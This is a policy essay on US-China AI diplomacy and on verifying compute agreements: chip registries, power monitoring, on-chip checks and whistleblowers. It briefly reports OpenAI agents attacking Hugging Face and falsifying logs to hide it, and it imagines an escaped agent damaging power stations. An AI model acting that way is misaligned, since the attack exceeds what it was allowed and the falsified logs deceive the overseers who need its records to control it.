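| Testing methods | Measuring how well a model can hack | Methods that bring out a model's best performance help a rival, or tests reveal secrets | Higher |

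Even a simple testing method can help developers make models more capable. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improves its results on many tasks, which makes the instruction useful to evaluators, and developers have built it into some products. Tests for false or biased answers are much safer to share than tests for hacking.

Biological weapons and cyberattacks are among the best reasons for China and the United States to cooperate, but they are a hard place to start because testing for them involves some of the most sensitive information. The two countries could more easily start with a common definition of an incident, similar to CICIR's proposal for shared terms, but that would do little to prevent incidents. Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperation but not its benefits, so the work they consider safest to share may not be the most useful.

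Some sharing already happens. By 2022 China had been the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers for several years, although Americans wrote most of those papers without foreign partners. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if other kinds of cooperation fail, because whichever country deploys superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to control it. Supporters of racing have reason to want this too, since they can't be sure that America will be first. However, safety research can also lead governments to deploy systems they had considered too dangerous, as Stafford and colleagues found in their model.

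### What China might do with American restraint

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary pause would fail because armed forces want the very abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking and operating without human help. Without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would carry on itself. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. But it argues that no opponent is certain to race and that one country's choices can influence another's. Roussel and colleagues add that both countries might pause out of self-interest if they feared a catastrophe enough.

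The risk of unilateral restraint depends on what a country gives up. America would lose little if it declined to start a crash programme for military dominance but its companies continued their ordinary work. It would risk much more by pausing all frontier development for two years. Someone could therefore reject the pause as too dangerous and still oppose the crash programme.

Another worry is that China would use cooperation to acquire technology. Bucknall and colleagues report that American joint ventures in China significantly boosted the country's technology industry, including its chip sector. But the United States has also gained knowledge from work done in China. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory there introduced residual networks, which greatly advanced AI everywhere. These examples support limiting what the two countries share. Common incident definitions would teach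 Chinese developers very little about building models.

Beijing could also drag talks out to gain time. That would hurt America only if it gave something up during them, for example by postponing new chip controls. If American labs kept working and existing chip controls stayed in place, fruitless talks would mostly waste officials' time, though the talks could also give legislators an excuse to put off rules for American companies.

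The last reply is that a large lead might persuade China to negotiate, as Anthropic and Aschenbrenner expect. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume America could build superintelligence without provoking a war. America would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. Aschenbrenner also assumes that Washington would use its position to make AI safe, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be under control.

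Nuclear history also gives this reply little support. America proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, after each had become able to destroy the other. This is only one case, but it suggests that rivals may bargain more readily when both are vulnerable. The alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 fits either view, because an American advance made Beijing more worried but also made Washington more willing to talk.

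### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of this dispute is about facts nobody knows yet. People disagree about how suddenly AI will improve, how hard it will be to control, whether it could defeat nuclear deterrence, and how Beijing would respond to an American bid for dominance. Experiments on current models can provide some evidence about control, but the effect of superintelligence on nuclear deterrence may stay unknown until somebody builds it.

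Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. In Katzke and Futerman's example, Chinese dominance is as bad as losing control of AI. Someone who thought it half as bad, and expected China to keep control of its AI, would accept up to a 20 per cent chance of Chinese dominance to avoid a 10 per cent risk of losing control. With those values, the American leaders in the example would have no reason to build.

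The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme position on such choices. When he and his colleagues worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the highest risk he would accept was three in a million. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. Aschenbrenner's fear of permanent dictatorship rests on a factual claim, that AI could make a dictatorship last for ever, and on a judgement about how much worse that would be than a temporary one.

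People also disagree about whose interests count. Katzke and Futerman, like *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is against a country's own interests, so a reader can accept their conclusion without caring about foreigners. Someone who counts everyone's interests equally has a further objection, because a country that gambled on superintelligence would endanger billions of people who had no say. But someone with the same concern for everyone could support racing if they were confident that America could control superintelligence and would use its power well.

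## Talks with China and the problem of verification

American and Chinese experts and officials have talked about the dangers of AI since 2023. They have produced several statements and a plan to warn each other about accidents, but no limit on what anyone may build. David Sacks thinks such a limit would be worthless because nobody could check that China was keeping to it.

### Unofficial talks

The earliest known contacts involving the companies were Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from rival countries. In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met in Geneva with experts from Tsinghua University and other state-backed Chinese institutions. The Financial Times revealed the meetings and reported that the Shaikh Group, a private mediator that works mainly in the Middle East, had convened them. The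 White House and British and Chinese officials knew about the meetings.

The participants discussed technical cooperation and policy proposals, some of which informed discussions around a UN Security Council meeting and Britain's AI summit that year. They also planned further talks on how to keep AI systems within each society's laws and values. One participant said there was no way to set international safety standards "without agreement between this set of actors". But ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, and Google DeepMind was briefed but did not attend. The American companies were therefore talking to Chinese academics, who could not make commitments for Chinese developers.

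The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, began in England that October. Andrew Yao, one of China's most prominent computer scientists, helped start them. According to the Financial Times, Yao and other Chinese scientists joined Western academics in November in warning that advanced AI would pose an "existential risk to humanity" in the coming decades. They wanted an international regulator, compulsory registration and audits of advanced systems, and procedures for shutting a system down instantly. They also wanted developers to spend 30 per cent of their research budgets on safety.

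The scientists met again in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for research on verification, or ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. A fourth meeting followed in Shanghai in July 2025. No government has adopted their proposals as binding limits, but the meetings show that leading Chinese scientists were worried about losing control of AI well before their government said much about it.

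### Why the first government talks stalled

Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who now runs national security policy at Anthropic, helped lead the American delegation. The Chinese delegation treated loss of control as an academic worry and wanted to discuss export controls instead.

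Two of the Americans involved explain this differently. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. He also thinks they found extreme risks abstract because they were less focused on AGI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the talks, doubts that China was ever so uninterested in AGI or so unaware of its dangers. Evidence about real accidents might change minds in Beijing if Sullivan is right, but it is less likely to if Chinese officials already understood the danger and were bargaining, as Remler's view implies.

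The Geneva meeting produced no agreement, but in November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower than a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, since it would still let AI analyse radar data or suggest targets. Neither side proposed a way to verify compliance. Sullivan called the statement "a breaking of the seal" and urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but the team showed little interest.

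Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Xiao wants practical cooperation to continue alongside competition.

### A request for Mythos

In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, held a meeting in Singapore that included Anthropic officials and Chinese experts. A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed the Anthropic officials to give Beijing access to Mythos, the company's newest model. Anthropic refused. La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*, which relies on unnamed people briefed on the conversations, says that the request was not an official demand from the Chinese government, but that such exchanges often prepare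 the way for formal diplomacy.

Officials at the White House's National Security Council were alarmed when they heard about the request, and some took it as a sign that Beijing would try every possible way to get Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had given Mythos to the American government and more than 40 companies and organisations to find and fix flaws in their software. China wanted to be able to do the same, but attackers can also use such a model to find flaws.

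In August, after the refusal, Chinese officials were worried that somebody could use Mythos to attack China, and asked why Anthropic would not let the country use its models for normal purposes. According to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, the officials planned no immediate action against Anthropic, but were preparing possible responses in case Washington punished Chinese AI companies. The options included sanctions and adding American developers to a list of restricted companies.

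Anthropic had good reason to refuse, since handing over the model would have defeated its policy on Chinese customers. But China will find it hard to trust American assurances about a model that Chinese experts can't examine. Anthropic could still warn Chinese software makers about specific flaws, or describe its tests, without giving anyone the model. The episode also makes unofficial talks riskier for companies, because a conversation at a conference can now alarm the White House.

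### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Mythos also helped to restart official talks. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of working together on development and governance. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described a less equal arrangement in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He said that America would put its own best practices and values into the rules "and then roll those out to the world", and that he did not think there would be any such discussions if China were ahead.

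Little happened over the summer. In July, the Washington Examiner reported in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) that the first AI dialogue under Trump was planned for the weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. Chinese state media then set conditions for talks. State television wanted American rules to bind American companies and asked Washington to distinguish real security threats from mere technological competition.

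The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the United States had already largely met the condition about its own companies. Washington had restricted the release of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that summer, and state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. The think tank is critical of Trump, but its view of this record is generous, because the administration kept its framework for testing models secret and Chinese officials could not see what rules it imposed.

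The same paper suggested five results for the September talks:

- a "red phone" for urgent warnings
- a shared definition of a genuine security threat
- a working group on pacing
- a promise to publish research on controlling AI
- a joint statement by the two presidents

It argued that the countries did not need to trust each other first. The Communist Party probably fears a hurried American lab more than any Chinese one, and it has a selfish reason to find out how Washington plans to prevent an accident. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown's research centre CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thought America could influence China by being honest about what had gone wrong at Hugging Face.

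Bessent focused on the red phone. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that he raised it with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. On 25 September the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting of the dialogue due by November. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

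The agreement did not mention pacing. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that the chip analyst Chris McGuire thought these modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. China is behind, but close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little desire to accept limits now.

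On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times. Trump and Xi met nine days later at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. In the interview that AsiaOne reported afterwards, Bessent discussed chips and the two leaders' understanding on military AI, but not any exchange of testing methods.

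The Chinese account was vaguer. Xi called for "communication and coordination" to address AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In its official summary, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

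Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. Bessent said that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, but he ruled out autonomy only for "major" military actions, and each army can decide for itself what counts as major. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

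### What an incident channel needs

A government can only warn another about accidents it knows about. China technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents at home. California requires frontier developers to do this, but Congress has passed no national equivalent. Even a legal duty to report would not guarantee a fast warning. By its own account, OpenAI took about a week to work out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

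The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report. Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's, because it did little damage. With a low threshold, both countries could also learn from near misses, but each would have to admit many embarrassing failures to a rival.

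Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A hotline is most useful for accidents. If an escaped American AI agent started damaging Chinese power stations, Washington would want to tell Beijing quickly that it was not an act of war. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe this, since a government that had ordered an attack might say the same thing. Sisson thinks the leaders themselves should hear quickly about anything that affects nuclear command systems.

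For this reason, the people at each end would need to be able to judge technical evidence. Triolo expects each country to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at its existing AI safety institutes. They could compare records of an attack and identify the model behind it, which a diplomat could not do. In an emergency they would also have to advise the other side on how to stop the agent.

A good warning may contain secrets the recipient could exploit, such as how capable an unreleased model is or details of a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. They might agree to immediately share only what the other country needs to defend itself, and to give the full explanation after engineers have fixed the flaw.

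A channel also works only if both sides answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Bessent's channel could fail in the same way, and the risk is greatest during a crisis, when the two governments would need it most.

### Is Sacks right that nobody can verify?

Sacks contrasted AI with Cold War arms control. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, as the Associated Press reported. AI is indeed harder to verify than missiles. Satellites can count missile silos, which have only one purpose, but a data centre that answers customers' questions can also train a dangerous model, and the finished model can be copied onto a few hard drives.

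But advanced AI also needs many specialised chips, which only a few factories can make, so most proposals for verification focus on the chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. They warn that many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been rigorously tested. Sacks is therefore mostly right about strict limits today, but wrong if he means that verification can never work.

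| Method | What it could detect | What would escape it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips missing from declared sites | Older, smuggled or secretly made chips | Feasible soon for new chips, hard for existing ones |
| Data-centre inspection | Removed chips and false declarations | Undeclared sites | Technically feasible, but no country has agreed to it |
| Power monitoring | Large undeclared sites | Small sites, and the purpose of the computing | Satellites can help now; meters need access |
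| On-chip mechanisms | A chip's location, and perhaps large training runs | Chips without the feature, or with a disabled one | Location checks are near; training records are still research |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false reports | Small, isolated or frightened teams | Possible in America, very hard in China |

### Counting chips

A registry would record the owner and location of every advanced chip from the factory onwards. Even small errors could leave enough chips unrecorded in China or the United States for a serious secret project. By CSIS's estimates for the end of 2025, a registry that missed 1 per cent of AI chips would omit 46,000 in China and 143,000 in the United States.

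Much larger numbers have escaped notice before. TSMC made nearly three million processor dies that ended up with Huawei despite American rules. A registry that covered only Nvidia and TSMC would also omit chips made in China's own factories, so inspectors would have to visit those too.

Inspectors could check a random sample of the registered chips instead of every one. If 1 per cent had disappeared, checking 300 would reveal at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time. Sampling would not detect the loss of chips that were never registered. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the chips were real. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers fooled inspectors with thousands of dummy servers. Inspectors could test each chip with a calculation that only a genuine one could finish in time, rather than rely on its label.

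Neither country would welcome these visits, since inspectors might learn a rival's secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI already complain of Chinese copying and would be reluctant to let Chinese officials into the buildings where they train their models.

### Looking for power and heat

Big data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. An Nvidia H200 uses up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling can roughly double that. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then draw about 140 megawatts, which requires large power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. A cluster of 5,000 would draw only about 7 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary commercial data centre.

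A cheat could split a project among twenty small sites, but training would slow down because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The cheat could also use one small site and wait. A training run that takes 100,000 chips three months would take 5,000 chips five years, but developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If the computing power needed fell by two-thirds a year, a project that started two years later could finish an equally good model on the same 5,000 chips in about seven months. A limit would therefore have to cover smaller and smaller clusters over time.

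Meters inside a data centre can reveal more than satellites can. Training a large model tends to keep thousands of chips working in step, while customers' requests rise and fall during the day, so power use could help inspectors distinguish training from serving customers. An operator who knew about the meters could run unnecessary calculations to disguise the pattern. Baker and colleagues therefore consider several independent checks, so that a cheating operator would have to defeat all of them at once.

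### Checks inside the chip

Location checks are the simplest on-chip mechanism. A trusted computer sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the computer measures how long the reply takes. A signal travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond through optical fibre, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia had moved to Beijing. Such checks seem close to practical use, since Nvidia plans to make some foreign cloud companies use its tracking technology, but they don't show what the chip is doing.

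In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a more ambitious design in which chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would give inspectors an account of the whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the run and check the results against the saved records. A developer that had trained a much larger model than it admitted could not easily produce an account that matched those records. The method would need new chip features and a secure place to repeat the calculations without revealing the model.

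Such records would reveal large training runs more easily than automated research. AI agents that write code and test ideas use the chips in much the same way as agents that work for customers. If most progress came from many small experiments, each might be too small to count as a training run. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to slow recursive self-improvement.

Each side would also distrust the other's chips. Chinese officials have already cited security concerns about Nvidia's chips, and an American feature that reports on Chinese data centres would confirm their fears. The Americans would have the same doubts about a Huawei chip's reports of its own compliance. The two countries could partly avoid this problem by designing monitoring devices together and attaching them to chips already in use, though the devices would still need protection from tampering.

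### People who know

Hardware checks could miss a secret military laboratory, but its staff would know about it. If 200 people work there and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent. In practice their decisions are linked, because a government can frighten everybody at once or choose people it trusts.

Whistleblowing would also work unevenly. American AI employees have resigned in protest, signed open letters and talked to newspapers. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a military project would risk prosecution for spying, and an American working on a classified project could also go to prison. An agreement could require both governments to protect people who report violations to inspectors and to let inspectors interview staff in private, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether China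 was honouring that protection. Espionage would fill part of the gap, as it did during the Cold War, though governments rarely want to reveal publicly how they detected a violation.

### How good the checks have to be

Verification has to catch cheating before the cheater gains too much from it, but it does not have to catch every violation. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, six months of undetected cheating gains about three months' work. American developers are probably four to nine months ahead, so a Chinese project that cheated for six months might close only part of the gap. A year of undetected cheating would gain six months' work and could close the gap entirely.

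China has no such cushion if American companies cheat, because they would extend a lead that China already fears. The United States also has about three times as many chips as China, which would make a secret project easier to hide. On these figures, China needs good checks more than America does, although Sacks presents verification as an American problem. Chinese experts who doubt that Washington would keep its promises may have this imbalance in mind.

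Nuclear arms control also started with imperfect checks. The United States and the Soviet Union verified compliance with their 1972 agreements using satellites and other methods that did not require entering the other country, and both promised not to interfere with these methods. They accepted regular inspections on each other's territory only in the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. They chose limits they could check, such as the number of launchers, and left out much that they could not. Governments may not have fifteen years to make the same progress on AI, but they could also start with limits they can check.

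The table puts possible agreements in order, starting with those that need the least checking.

| Agreement | What each side would have to check | When it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms and testing methods | Almost nothing | Now |
| Warnings about accidents | Whether the other side hid a serious one | Once companies have to report at home |
| Safety tests before release | That the tests were honest and covered the released model | Now for open-weight models; closed ones need outside access |
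| A limit on the largest training runs | The number, location and use of chips | After new inspections and tests of the equipment |
| A limit on automated AI research, or a full pause | All of that, plus work inside ordinary data centres and secret projects | Furthest away |

Sacks's objection is weak against the agreements in the top two rows. If China shared a useless testing method, American experts could ignore it. If it hid an accident that damaged American computers, the victims would probably notice. His objection is strongest against a pause, because one undiscovered project could gain a great deal while everyone else had stopped.

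Promises about military AI would be very hard to check. An army can change a drone's software in minutes, and it can claim human control even if the person approving targets never reviews them. The 2024 nuclear promise may still hold, because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war. The broader Shenzhen understanding is weaker, because drones that could attack without waiting for permission would give an army an advantage when an enemy was jamming radio links. Each side would expect the other to use that advantage.

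Research on verification methods can begin before anyone accepts a limit, and Bucknall and colleagues rate it among the easier kinds of research for rivals to share. The two governments could, for example, let each other's engineers try to cheat a monitoring device in a test data centre that held no valuable models. A device that survived attacks from both sides would give an American president better grounds for signing a limit than a promise from Beijing would.
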